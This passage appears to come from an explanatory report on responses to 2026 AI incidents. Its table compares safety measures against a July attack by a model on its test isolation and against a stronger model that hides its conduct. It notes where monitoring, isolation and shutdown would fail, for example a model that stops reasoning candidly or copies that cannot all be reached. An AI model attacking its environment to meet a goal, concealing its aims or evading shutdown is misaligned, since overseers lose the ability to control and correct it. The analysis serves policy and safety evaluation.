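A narrow repair prevents nearly the same failure from happening again. A response addresses larger risks if it would also help when the cause was different or when a stronger model was trying to avoid detection. Some of the 2026 responses could do both.

| Response | Against a repeat of the July attack | Against a stronger model that hid its conduct |
|---|---|---|
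| Stronger isolation | Would probably prevent it | Would help until the model found a weakness |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Would probably catch it sooner | Little help if the model stopped writing candidly |
| Credit for stopping on impossible tasks | Would reduce the reason to attack | Would leave any other aims in place |
| Power to order a shutdown | No help until somebody noticed | Useful only if people noticed in time and could reach every copy |
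| Independent audits | Could find the weak isolation, if auditors saw internal tests | Could find signs of hidden aims, with enough access |
| Slower training | Would delay it | Would give researchers more time |
| Ban on superintelligence | Might not apply to such agents | Could prevent anyone from building the model, if governments enforced it everywhere |

The first three were fairly narrow changes that OpenAI made or planned after the attack. Slower training was broader, but both companies did it voluntarily and could reverse it. The shutdown power and the ban, which would matter most in a much larger failure, were still proposals. For audits, companies had admitted some outside evaluators, but no federal law required them to.

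This doesn't show that companies and governments respond more to incidents than to general warnings, because the people who gave general warnings were mostly asking for much more. A company can decide by itself to disconnect a test from the internet, and can do so without much difficulty, whereas a ban on superintelligence needs a legislature and probably an agreement with China. A fairer comparison would look at requests of similar size, such as whether companies let outside evaluators in more readily after an incident than after a warning. METR had access to Anthropic's monitoring in March, before any of the July incidents, which suggests that an incident isn't always what leads a company to let evaluators in.
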